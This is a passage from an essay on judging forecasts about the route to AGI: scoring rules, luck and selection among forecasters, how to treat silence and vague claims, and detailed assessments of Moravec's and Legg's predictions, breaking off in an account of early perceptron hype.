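If neural networks had failed, the judge would have learned much less. Ruth gave failure 80% and Carl gave it 95%, a ratio of only 1.19 to 1 in Carl's favour, which would have moved the judge from 50% to 54% confidence in him. A judge learns a lot at once when an unlikely outcome happens, but a sceptic gains only a little each time one doesn't, and so needs many such forecasts to build a reputation. If Ruth's probabilities are correct, the judge would need about 21 forecasts of this kind, on average, before the record favoured her by 20 to 1, and the first route to AGI can supply only one.

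Some wrong forecasts have good arguments behind them. A member of an AI forum recalls one from about 2018 to 2021. In 2018 OpenAI had claimed that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. The forecast was that at this rate a single run would cost around $1 trillion by 2025, so the trend had to break by then, and an "AI winter" would follow unless AGI came first. OpenAI's figure was probably wrong. The true doubling time seems to have been six to ten months, which left room for growth to continue. Another member granted that the argument had been good at the time, but said that the people who had predicted fast progress were right and deserved the credit. The next commenter agreed, and saw no sense in giving people credit for being wrong for reasons that others could follow.

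That seems right about credit for accuracy, but it doesn't mean the people who trusted OpenAI's figure were careless. The result is useful here mainly because it shows a critic which premise failed, and the critic can then ask whether anyone could have checked that premise in time.

### Scoring a whole record

A third person who had said 90% would beat Ruth by 4.5 to 1 under the same arithmetic that puts her ahead of Carl. If we judge by one success, the forecaster who gave it the highest probability always comes out ahead. The solution is to grade all of a person's forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that compares a stated probability with what happened.

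The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity, which later forecasts cannot offset.

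Both rules reward honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance of happening can expect an average Brier score of 0.16 if he reports 20%, and a worse score of 0.65 if he reports 90% to attract attention.

In a hypothetical example, four new approaches to AI appear one at a time, and two people estimate how likely each is to succeed. An enthusiast always says 90% and a moderate always says 20%. The first three approaches fail and the fourth succeeds.

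| | Enthusiast's Brier score | Moderate's Brier score | Enthusiast's log score | Moderate's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three failures | 0.81 | 0.04 | −2.30 | −0.22 |
| The success | 0.01 | 0.64 | −0.11 | −1.61 |
| Total | 2.44 | 0.76 | −7.01 | −2.28 |

The moderate clearly wins overall on both rules but loses the last round, which is the one people will remember. The log scores also connect to Bayes' rule, because the difference between two people's totals is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Each of the three failures favoured the moderate by 8 to 1, or 512 to 1 together, and the success favoured the enthusiast by 4.5 to 1. The whole record therefore favours the moderate by about 114 to 1, but a judge who saw only the last round would wrongly favour the enthusiast.

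If the next three approaches also succeeded, making four successes out of seven, the enthusiast would move slightly ahead of the moderate on the Brier score. The moderate would still be slightly ahead on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely. Neither would be well calibrated, since 57% of the approaches would have succeeded.

To tell whether the real enthusiasts for neural networks resemble this one, we would have to check the historical record for how many earlier bets they made and lost.

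### Lucky winners

If enough people make predictions, some can be right by luck. Suppose 200 people in 2005 each picked one of eight routes to AGI at random. About 25 of them would have picked the right one. Each of the 25 could now point to a correct prediction, probably with a reason attached, even though they had only guessed.

*What we can learn from Paul the octopus* describes the same effect with longer odds. Paul, who lived in a German aquarium, became famous during the 2010 football World Cup for picking eight winners out of eight. The chance of calling eight coin tosses correctly is one in 256. Thousands of pundits made predictions about the tournament, so some were likely to finish with perfect records whether or not they understood football. Picking the right route to AGI out of eight by chance is much easier.

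A correct forecast is still some evidence of skill. Suppose 20 of the 200 people are experts with an even chance of naming the right route, and the other 180 guess. About 10 experts and 22 or 23 guessers will be right. If we know only that someone was right, the chance that he is an expert rises from 10% to about 31%. He deserves more attention than before, but he is still more likely to be a guesser.

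People today usually hear only about the forecasters who turned out to be right, because nobody has a reason to dig up the forecasts of the other 170 or so. Knowing about this selective recall offers little protection against it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people a set of successful companies whose founders had all either dropped out of college or graduated, and asked them to bet on a new company. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but the examples still influenced their bets.

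Selection matters more when the pool of forecasters is larger, because a larger pool is more likely to include someone who was right by luck. There were so few early AI-safety thinkers that one of them being right by luck would have been a modest coincidence. The people now praised for foreseeing deep learning come from a much larger pool of AI researchers, roboticists and futurists.

### Why a correct bold call can be a bad sign

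Guessers are at least no worse than anybody else. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang made the stronger claim that a correct prediction of an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement. They used forecasts of measures such as inflation and interest rates that about 50 economists had given the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2002 and July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction (Keohane, 2011, *That guy who called the big one?*).

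In a *Harvard Business Review* interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) said that the economists who were best at predicting extreme outcomes did worse overall. The economist who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5%, while the others missed by 17.4% on average. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in two successive rounds, then came first for 2005. He had visited a company that couldn't make its $250 jeans fast enough, concluded that people must have money to spend, and raised his forecasts for growth and inflation.

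The explanation is simple. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, and people who overreact to a striking fact predict them often. Imagine 100 years, ten of which bring a financial crisis. A careful economist predicts a crisis four times and is right three times. A reckless one predicts a crisis in 50 years chosen at random and is right about five times. The reckless economist has more successes to boast of, and about 45 false alarms against the careful economist's one. If the two types are equally common, a judge who hears only that somebody called this year's crisis should think by 5 to 3 that the person is reckless. (These numbers are invented too.)

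The rule that favoured Ruth over Carl gives a different answer here because the judge knows something different. In their case, the judge knew what each had said about one event and assumed that one of them was sound. Here the judge also knows that one type of forecaster raises false alarms. Statisticians call a related problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, predicting catastrophe every time becomes a good strategy.

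Daily Speculations, a trading blog, objected that Denrell and Fang used only three years of data and a measure of accuracy that its reviewer had never seen. The complaint about three years is fair. Fifty economists forecasting the same few years all face the same events, so their results aren't independent, and the bold ones might have looked better in different years. But *Predicting the Next Big Thing* also derives the result from a formal model and reports two laboratory experiments consistent with it.

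Denrell goes too far in the interview when he says that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". How much they show about competence depends on how often the same person's bold predictions fail. Keohane's own example shows how hard this is to find out. Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, warned in 2006 of the coming housing crash. Keohane then lists three later predictions that failed, such as that oil would stay below $40 a barrel throughout 2009, when it ended the year just under $80. But Keohane is a journalist who chose those misses to support a point, so they are no fairer a sample than one famous hit. We would need the complete list of Roubini's forecasts to know how often he is wrong.

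Fang extends the warning to people who foresee a wildly successful new technology. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, she worries that awards for the best forecaster may go to "a procession of cranks". The warning applies to those who backed neural networks as the route to AGI in 2005, because theirs was a minority position. People now remember Hans Moravec and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, as having been right. The warning is no reason to dismiss them, but an assessment of either man should include his other predictions. The same goes for the early AI-safety thinkers, who made bold claims on many subjects besides neural networks.

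### Scoring people who said nothing

Most people made no forecast about the route to AGI, and forecasters disagree about whether that should count against them. When Turner and Vaniver argued about this, Vaniver accepted that Yudkowsky could not earn credit for a secret prediction without a cryptographic hash, but thought it "less obvious" that he should lose credit for not having made one.

Turner answered with the principle of conservation of expected evidence, a phrase from Yudkowsky's own blog. If finding something would raise a person's confidence in a claim, looking and failing to find it must lower that confidence. Otherwise the person could expect, before looking, to become more confident, and should have been more confident already. Turner would have thought better of Yudkowsky's foresight if he had produced a hashed prediction of deep learning, so Turner had to think slightly worse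 of it when none appeared.

Vaniver agreed that this holds for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, but thought that for real ones it depends on how predictions are scored. One scheme he described takes points from everybody who failed to make a correct prediction, including people who made none, and gives them to those who did. The other takes points only from people who predicted wrongly. He thought the second was closer to some recent theories of how limited reasoners should learn, such as logical induction, in which imaginary traders bet on whether statements are true and lose nothing if they place no bet. Turner liked the comparison and said he would think about it further.

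Turner is right about the direction, though the size of the effect can be tiny. Suppose good forecasters had a 10% chance of publishing a correct prediction about neural networks, and poor ones 2%. Publishing one would raise a judge's confidence that someone is a good forecaster from 50% to 83%. Publishing nothing would lower it only from 50% to 48%. For a chemist or a novelist even that would be too much, because nobody expected them to comment. For a person whose work depended on which route came first, the figures might be 60% and 20%, and then silence would lower the judge's confidence to 33%. A good reason to keep quiet, such as not wanting to advertise a dangerous technique, makes good forecasters less likely to publish and so makes silence less telling. (All these figures are again only illustrations.)

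Vaniver's preferred scheme is practical because it doesn't penalize silence. Everybody is silent about nearly everything, so a judge who penalized silence would need a list of all the questions people might have answered. But the scheme also protects people who mock others' ideas and never commit themselves, as well as critics who made no forecast in 2005 and now call the result obvious.

A judge can instead compare each forecaster with total ignorance. Someone who knew nothing and had eight routes to choose from would give each 12.5%, for a log score of −2.08 on the one that succeeded. A forecaster who gave that route 20% scores −1.61, which is better than ignorance, while one who gave it 5% scores −3.00, which is worse. But the verdict depends on how the judge divides up the routes. If she recognises only two, symbolic AI and neural networks, ignorance means giving each 50%, and the forecaster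 who said 20% now scores worse than ignorance.

### Scoring vague claims

Yudkowsky disparaged neural networks but gave no number or date, so his remarks can't be graded with a scoring rule. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) calls such statements "vague-verbiage" predictions and gives the example that, all else equal, a certain path might lead to a certain outcome. Because all else is never equal and anything might happen, no result can show that the speaker was wrong.

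A critic can still sometimes judge a vague claim by translating it into a range of probabilities. If a dismissive remark about neural networks could fairly mean anything from 2% to 20%, its log score lies between −3.91 and −1.61. That range runs from much worse than the eight-route ignorance standard of −2.08 to somewhat better, so the remark can't be scored. If the whole range fell on one side of the standard, the critic could give a verdict without settling exactly what the author meant.

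A critic who turns a forecaster's words into probabilities has to treat similar words the same way. Yudkowsky dismissed symbolic AI even more firmly than neural networks, and so far he looks right about symbolic AI. A critic who reads his scorn for neural networks as "almost no chance" has to read his scorn for symbolic AI the same way, and credit him for that forecast.

A claim that neural networks will never produce general intelligence has no date on which it comes true, and it counts as false only once people agree that neural networks have produced it. People don't yet agree on that, but we can already score the narrower question of whether neural networks would overtake their rivals. Yudkowsky's defenders can reasonably object that he never gave odds on that question, but then they can't claim that he got it right either.

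## Were Moravec and Legg right, or only remembered as right?

Hans Moravec and Shane Legg both published dates for human-level AI before deep learning took off, whereas Yudkowsky never gave a date for the success of neural networks. Moravec, who ran the mobile robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, gave his forecasts in *Mind Children* (1988), a 1998 paper, and *Robot* (1999). Legg gave his on a blog between 2009 and 2011, around the time he co-founded DeepMind.

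Moravec and Legg's writings only partly support their reputation for having foreseen deep learning. Both men expected cheap computing power to matter far more than most AI researchers did, and they were right. But Moravec thought neural networks were a dead end, and Legg relied partly on brain research that contributed little to today's systems. It is too early to judge either man's date for human-level AI.

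### How much computing does a brain do?

Moravec got his main idea from working on a very slow robot, the Stanford Cart, in the 1970s. It stood still for 10 to 15 minutes while its computer processed what the camera saw, then rolled forward a metre and stopped again, according to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview with him. The computers he could use ran about a million instructions a second (1 MIPS). His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought such machines were fast enough and that the field lacked only ideas. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled McCarthy's joke that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec decided instead that the computers were too slow, and tried to work out how much computing a brain does.

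Moravec's best-known calculation, which Bostrom cited, is in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). He estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, which makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations a second.

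This was his third estimate. In 1974 he had counted switching operations in the brain and got 10¹². For *Mind Children* he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. For the later figure he scaled up by volume instead, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His estimate rose a hundredfold in about 25 years.

Critics attacked Moravec's method at once. The economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg both replied in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998). Sandberg doubted that the retina, a thin, highly optimised sheet of tissue, could represent the whole brain. His own estimate, based on the wiring of the cortex, was 100 times higher. Moravec admitted that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had one to compare with a program. He also thought his estimate could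 be too high or too low.

Moravec found weak support in chess for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and Moravec could have explained a match with a machine ten times faster or slower just as easily by choosing a different one.

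A bad estimate of the brain's computing power changes the predicted date surprisingly little, though. A hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, and by about ten if it doubles every eighteen months. So the rough agreement between Moravec's hardware dates and the arrival of capable AI is weak evidence that his retina calculation was right.

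### The hardware arrived early

In *Mind Children* Moravec wrote that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Both came sooner, so his forecast was too cautious. In 2004 he noted that Virginia Tech had just connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that passed 10¹³ for about $6 million. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card that went on sale for $699 in 2017, could do about 1.1 × 10¹³. The graphics card comparison is loose, because such a card repeats simple arithmetic on many numbers at once and isn't equivalent to the general-purpose computers on Moravec's chart.

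Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has written a good deal about Moravec, is more generous. His *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) calls the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate" in interview questions he generated with a language model. It was accurate in the sense that few people in 1988 would have come within fifteen years of the truth.

But an AI needs more than hardware that matches a brain. The Virginia Tech machine had the power that Moravec had thought sufficient in 1988, but nobody knew what software to run on it. He had estimated the power needed to do what an adult brain does, but a machine also has to learn how to do it. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern's essay on OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, gives the computation used to train that model as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second.)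 A computer running at the 10¹³ operations a second estimated in *Mind Children* would have needed about 1,000 years to train GPT-3, which was still well short of human level.

In 2023 Gwern wrote that Moravec had done "pretty good" overall but had downplayed training. This seems unfair, because Moravec's 1998 paper described big factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, that would work through large sets of training examples and then copy the results into huge numbers of cheaper machines. If the robot runs at 10¹⁴, the factory computer runs at 10¹⁷ and could train GPT-3 in about 36 days. The figure of 1,000 was only an illustration, so the match with GPT-3 may be a coincidence. But AI companies now train once at great expense and then copy the result, as Moravec described twenty years in advance.

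He missed the economic consequence of his own point about copying. In the same paper he asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial human when there were millions of inexpensive natural ones, and concluded that AI would have to wait for cheap computers. But because a trained model can be copied, a company can spread the cost of one training run over all its customers.

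### What year did Moravec predict?

Even people who agree about Moravec's hardware claims disagree about when he expected human-level AI. In a 2021 essay on forecasts drawn from biology, Yudkowsky read *Mind Children* as predicting AGI for about 2010, which had plainly failed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called this uncharitable and probably a misreading. He thought Yudkowsky's reading came from the sentence that gives one date for a supercomputer and another for a personal computer, and that Moravec meant AI would have its major effects sometime between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, cited a reader's note that page 68 contains the words "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028.

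Another reader then checked the book and found that the forty years referred to computing power on a personal computer. Two pages later, Moravec described the robot that would work beside people in half a century, around 2038. It would reason "astonishingly better" than a human, and would see and move roughly as well as one.

So Yudkowsky's reading is wrong. The book gives 2010 as the date when a very expensive computer would be powerful enough, and Moravec did not expect anyone to devote such a computer to AI. But some of his own statements, if taken literally, lead readers to treat a date for the hardware as a date for the AI. The 1998 paper begins with the claim that AI improves at the same pace as researchers get faster hardware. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview of *Robot*, Moravec likewise wrote that the growth of computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines.

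Yudkowsky also suggested that by 1998 Moravec might have been updating an argument that had come to look less likely over the previous ten years. Moravec did revise it, raising the target tenfold. But he also found that computing costs had begun to fall faster, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. In *Robot* he expected a $1,000 computer to reach the new target by about 2030, the same year he had given in *Mind Children* for one to reach the old target.

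The argument continues, and sources differ on the date Moravec predicted. In July 2026 *New York* magazine published a long profile of him by Dan Kagan-Kans. Infobae's Spanish-language report on the profile, *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), says he made the forecast in 1988 and gives his date as 2028, while Gwern's list of questions gives "roughly 2040". The later date matches a summary of *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), a *Wired* interview, which says Moravec expected human-level robots by 2040. Elon University's database of old predictions records his claim from the same interview that by 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. The summary line of Moravec's 1999 magazine article *Rise of the Robots* says that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

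Moravec had also given much earlier dates. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble the necessary computing power in about ten years, and by the end of the 1970s he thought an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could do it in about twenty. These shouldn't be counted as failures, because both depended on money that nobody spent. Gwern's complaint that Moravec tended to expect things too early applies more to his predictions about robots than to these dates.

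With so many dates on record, an admirer can choose the one that looks best. According to Infobae, Kagan-Kans found Moravec's method crude but thought the prediction had proved right. That verdict is premature in late 2026, because even 2028 hasn't come and people still dispute whether any existing system is an AGI. Moravec was more careful. When asked whether the forecast still stood, he said that things were more or less on track and that it wouldn't take much longer.

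### He expected learning but not neural networks

Moravec did not forecast the success of neural networks. When Sandberg asked in 1998 how much algorithms mattered, Moravec replied that methods "more situation-specialized than neural nets seem to be much superior for robots". He thought robots had better options because they had fast step-by-step processors, while the brain was limited to shallow masses of very slow components. Both the claim and his reason for it proved wrong. Deep learning succeeded on graphics chips, which do thousands of simple calculations in parallel, somewhat as a brain does.

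Moravec's recent recollections match what he wrote in 1998. Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks down the corridor from him at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, and Moravec did not take the work seriously. In the 2026 interview, as Huxiu reports it, he compared neural networks to a cargo cult, in which people build control towers and aeroplanes out of bamboo and expect real ones to follow. He thought Hinton was imitating a structure he didn't understand. Yudkowsky made nearly the same objection in his 2006 remark about alchemy. Hindsight bias would have led Moravec to remember taking neural networks more seriously than he did, so his admission is fairly believable even without the 1998 text.

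Moravec expected an advanced AI to consist of custom-built modules, with people specifying every detail of its motives. Bostrom's 1998 forecast was closer to the route that succeeded.

But Moravec was right that machines would acquire more and more of their knowledge by learning. In the 1998 paper, he described how programs that read printed text in the late 1980s, on computers of about 10 MIPS, used feature detectors that people had built by hand. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones learned everything that way. He also cited Carnegie Mellon's speech recogniser Sphinx II, which learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. It stored what it learned in statistical tables called Markov models, which are not neural networks. Moravec therefore chose correctly if the choice of route was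 between writing knowledge by hand and learning it, but wrongly if it was between neural networks and everything else.

Hanson found the weakest point in Moravec's argument at the time. Progress had followed hardware in fields such as chess and speech recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need a lot of computing. They had chosen problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew, and Hanson questioned why faster computers would help there. Moravec replied that human intuition needed both trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge, and that robots would build up the foundation in stages, as evolution had. He granted that something other than computing would limit progress in extreme cases, but thought computing was the limit then. Hanson was right that knowledge was a separate requirement. People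 met it by putting an enormous amount of text on the internet, which Moravec's answer did not mention.

Later evidence mostly favours Moravec on how much computing matters. Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern one. A team with modern software could have won that championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, and a team with modern hardware could have won on less than a thousandth. But he pointed out that the old program could hardly reach the standard of 2015 on any computer, so by that measure software matters far more. Hardware made better methods possible, but somebody still had to find them, and Moravec looked for them in the wrong place.

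### The robots were late

In *Robot*, Moravec laid out four generations of general-purpose robots. The first, around 2010, would be about as capable as a lizard. The second, around 2020, would learn like a mouse. A monkey-like generation would follow around 2030 and a human-like one around 2040. He expected the robots to pay for the research, because better vision or movement earns money sooner in a robot than in an office computer.

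That hasn't happened. By 2010 the only robots that households had bought in large numbers were simple vacuum cleaners and toys. Moravec has owned several robot vacuum cleaners, and he told his interviewer that the latest was the first to do what he had expected of one in the 1980s. Meanwhile, language models without bodies learned to write essays and computer programs. This fits poorly with a forecast that machines would learn to perceive and move first and to reason later. But it fits the observation known as Moravec's paradox, that abstract reasoning is easier for a computer than the things any one-year-old can do.

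Even Gwern's praise is hard to reconcile with this record. *The Scaling Hypothesis* credits pioneers such as Moravec with predicting that computing would be cheap enough for insect-level systems in the 2010s, and says the forecast was holding up. But in 1998 Moravec had already placed Navlab, a self-driving van of the 1990s, level with a housefly on his own scale.

### Legg's dates and reasons

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), is about what intelligence is, and gives little reason to favour one route to AGI over another. He defined an agent's intelligence as the reward it can expect to earn across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. An agent could score well whether it used a neural network, symbolic rules or anything else.

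In December 2009, Legg wrote on his blog that for ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He gave a probability distribution in which 2025 was the most likely year, 2028 was the average, and there was a 90% chance of a date between 2018 and 2036. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. At the end of that year he said that his forecast had not changed, and described it as a log-normal curve, which rises quickly to a peak and then has a long tail of later dates. But he had not settled how long the tail was, since his 2009 distribution left a 5% chance of a date after 2036 and his 2011 interview left a 10% chance of one after 2050.

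It is too early to say whether Legg was right. If his probability curve starts at the end of 2009, peaks in 2025 and has a mean of 2028, its median is around the end of 2026. By October 2026, nearly half of the probability he assigned falls on dates that have already passed. If AGI still hasn't arrived in 2030, his forecast will look a little early, but hardly refuted.

Legg's nearer-term claims are more useful because their dates have passed. At the end of 2011 he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of them learned, and would solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 separate neural networks could do each of these things to some extent, but no single system did them all. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was a single network that captioned pictures, chatted, played video games and stacked blocks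 with a robot arm, but it didn't process audio. Legg's prediction was about two and a half years too early, or a little more by a strict standard.

Gwern argued in 2023 that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and that even Legg had been right partly for the wrong reasons. He thought half of Legg's confidence came from projections of computing power like Moravec's and half from excitement over the neuroscience of the mid-2000s. By his account, DeepMind planned to combine brain-inspired modules with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Most of that research is now forgotten, and biology had little influence on the transformer.

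Legg's 2009 post partly supports this. He was impressed by how closely the brain's reward system resembled known reinforcement learning algorithms, and he treated the brain as a sensible design for an AGI. Reinforcement learning has since become an important stage in training language models, but it comes after a stage in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and his picture didn't include that earlier stage.

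Gwern leaves out the other half of the post, in which Legg doubted that neuroscientists who study the cortex would be of much use to AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would fill the gap first, and that within ten years researchers would have layered models that could learn patterns that unfold over time, generate new examples of them, and do the cortex's job in an AGI. He listed several candidates, including the deep belief networks that Hinton had introduced in 2006. None of those methods is in wide use today, but a language model is a layered network that learns patterns in sequences and generates new ones, and GPT-2 came out in 2019, within his ten years. Legg was right about the kind of method, so his forecast was better than Gwern's summary implies.

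He also wrote this four years after the end of 2005, when he could already see Hinton's new results. The post's only evidence of his earlier views is his own statement that he had been predicting 2025 since about 1999.

### The two records side by side

| Forecast | Date given | Outcome by October 2026 | Did the stated reason hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ operations a second for $10 million | Before 2010 | Reached by 2004, for about $6 million | Yes, computing kept getting cheaper |
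| Moravec, 1988: the same for $1,000 | By 2030 | Reached about 2017 on graphics cards | Mostly, though through parallel chips |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ operations a second can match a brain | None | Unknown | Untested |
| Moravec, 1998: programs will learn more of what they know | None | Correct | Yes |
| Moravec, 1998: specialised methods will beat neural networks in robots | None | Wrong so far | No |
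| Moravec, 1999: robots like lizards, then like mice | 2010, then 2020 | Late | No, robots did not lead the way |
| Moravec, 1988–1999: human-level machines | From 2028 to 2050, depending on the text | Disputed | Computing yes, hand-built modules no |
| Legg, 2009: layered learning models can stand in for the cortex | By 2019 | Roughly correct | Yes in general, but not the methods he listed |
| Legg, 2011: proto-AGI | By the end of 2019 | Nearly, in 2022 | Partly |
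| Legg, 2009–2011: human-level AGI | Most likely 2025, average 2028 | Disputed | Computing yes, neuroscience mostly no |

### Others who made the same argument

Several other people reasoned from hardware, and most of them got similar dates. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast in 1999 that machines would pass as human in conversation by 2029, and expected engineers to get much of the software by reverse-engineering the brain. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2006 that the great events of history were coming at ever shorter intervals that would converge around 2040, but added that the pattern might only reflect how people remember the past. Hugo de Garis, a researcher in Japan, tried and failed to build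 an artificial brain from programmable chips that simulated neurons.

These successes should not be counted as four or five separate confirmations, because the forecasters were connected. Huxiu describes Kurzweil's charts of accelerating progress as deeply influenced by Moravec. Legg has said that he formed his view after reading Kurzweil, and he wrote his thesis at the Swiss institute that Schmidhuber helped to direct. Whether Moravec was right because of a sound argument or by luck, the others could have been right for the same reason.

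The argument also gives no basis for predicting which route will win. Schmidhuber, de Garis, Kurzweil and Moravec agreed about hardware but disagreed about almost everything that would run on it. Schmidhuber and de Garis backed neural networks, and Schmidhuber had co-invented one of the most successful kinds, the LSTM, in 1997. Kurzweil wanted to copy the brain, and Moravec wanted specialised modules. De Garis was closer than Moravec on the route, but few people remember him as having been right.

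### The case for skill

Moravec based his belief in computing power on years of watching robots fail for lack of it, and he held to it against his own adviser and most of his field. He explained why it should be true, and by 1998 he could show that reading machines and speech recognisers had improved as he would expect. He also predicted that learning would take over from hand-written programs as computers grew more powerful, which a lucky guesser would have had no reason to do. The early AI-safety thinkers Yudkowsky and Bostrom knew the argument, since both discussed Moravec's ideas on mailing lists in the 1990s. Bostrom built on it. Yudkowsky mocked futurists who blamed slow computers for AI's failures, but Moravec has clearly turned out to be closer to the truth on that point.

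The case for Legg is stronger in some ways. He gave probabilities where Moravec usually gave a single year, and he published them annually, so anyone could check whether he had quietly changed his mind. What he expected within a decade was close to what happened. He also acted on the forecast by starting a company in 2010, two years before the ImageNet result. That took more commitment than writing a blog post, though founders whose companies failed showed the same commitment.

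Both men deserve credit for seeing how much computing would matter, and Legg deserves some credit for foreseeing the kind of learning that would make use of it. The exact years they predicted deserve much less. Moravec seems to agree about his own predictions. When his interviewer praised his foresight, he said that sometimes you just get lucky. Someone who had trusted Moravec completely in 2005 would have expected AGI to come from fast computers running specialised modules in robots, and would have paid no attention to Hinton.

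## How had earlier confident predictions for neural networks fared?

Anyone in 2005 who heard that neural networks would lead to AGI could look up how similar predictions had turned out. Researchers and their sponsors had been making them since 1958, and nearly all the ones with deadlines had failed. This record is less damning than it looks, because newspapers and later writers exaggerated some of the claims, and people who backed other routes had done no better.

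### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed an early neural network called the perceptron. A grid of light sensors fed a layer of "association units" through random connections, and each unit's output counted toward one answer or another. Learning strengthened the units whose output had counted toward the right answer. The US Navy's research office paid for the work, and in July 1958 Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulated perceptron to reporters in Washington. It correctly reported whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials.

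*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes two *New York Times* reports on the perceptron. The first said the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", a prediction people often blame on Rosenblatt. In the second, Rosenblatt said that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that print, handwriting and spoken commands were within reach. He said translating speech would take one more step, which he called difficult. He gave no dates for any of this, but the Navy said it expected to finish, in about a year, a perceptron that could read and write. The machine that Cornell built could learn to tell simple shapes and letters apart.

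Rosenblatt's article from that summer, *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton* (1958), is both bolder and more careful than the news reports. He claimed to have proved that one kind of perceptron would form meaningful concepts in any environment without human training. He imagined automatic pilots, and a robot passenger that would describe new worlds for space scientists. But he added that nobody could evaluate such speculation yet, that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future", and that the next stage might take two years or ten.

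Newspapers made the hype worse, but they did not invent it. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes Rosenblatt as claiming that it "would be possible" to build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line. That claim is wild, but no one could check it as a forecast. His 1959 claim that the perceptron could have original ideas is harder to excuse, because it described a machine he already had.

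The real perceptron judged similarity by overlap, so one that had learned to recognise a square in one place would not recognise the same square elsewhere. Rosenblatt admitted this, and in 1962 he published a list of fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier connections in a network with several layers. He also complained that the press had covered the first announcement with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

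In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical critique of neural networks. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) describes an official history in which they showed that neural networks could not progress, and researchers rightly gave up. Olazaran argues that this version prevailed because symbolic AI had won the money and the institutions. He was a sociologist who believed that rhetoric and allies settle scientific disputes, so he was likely to distrust the winners' account. But he also found that the main neural-network groups were already in serious trouble by the mid-1960s because they could not train networks with several layers. The book's main theorems concerned networks with a single layer of adjustable connections, and by 1986 backpropagation could train several layers. A careful reader in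 2005 could therefore have known that the most famous failure of neural networks had a specific cause, and that researchers had since found a way around it.

### The boom of the late 1980s

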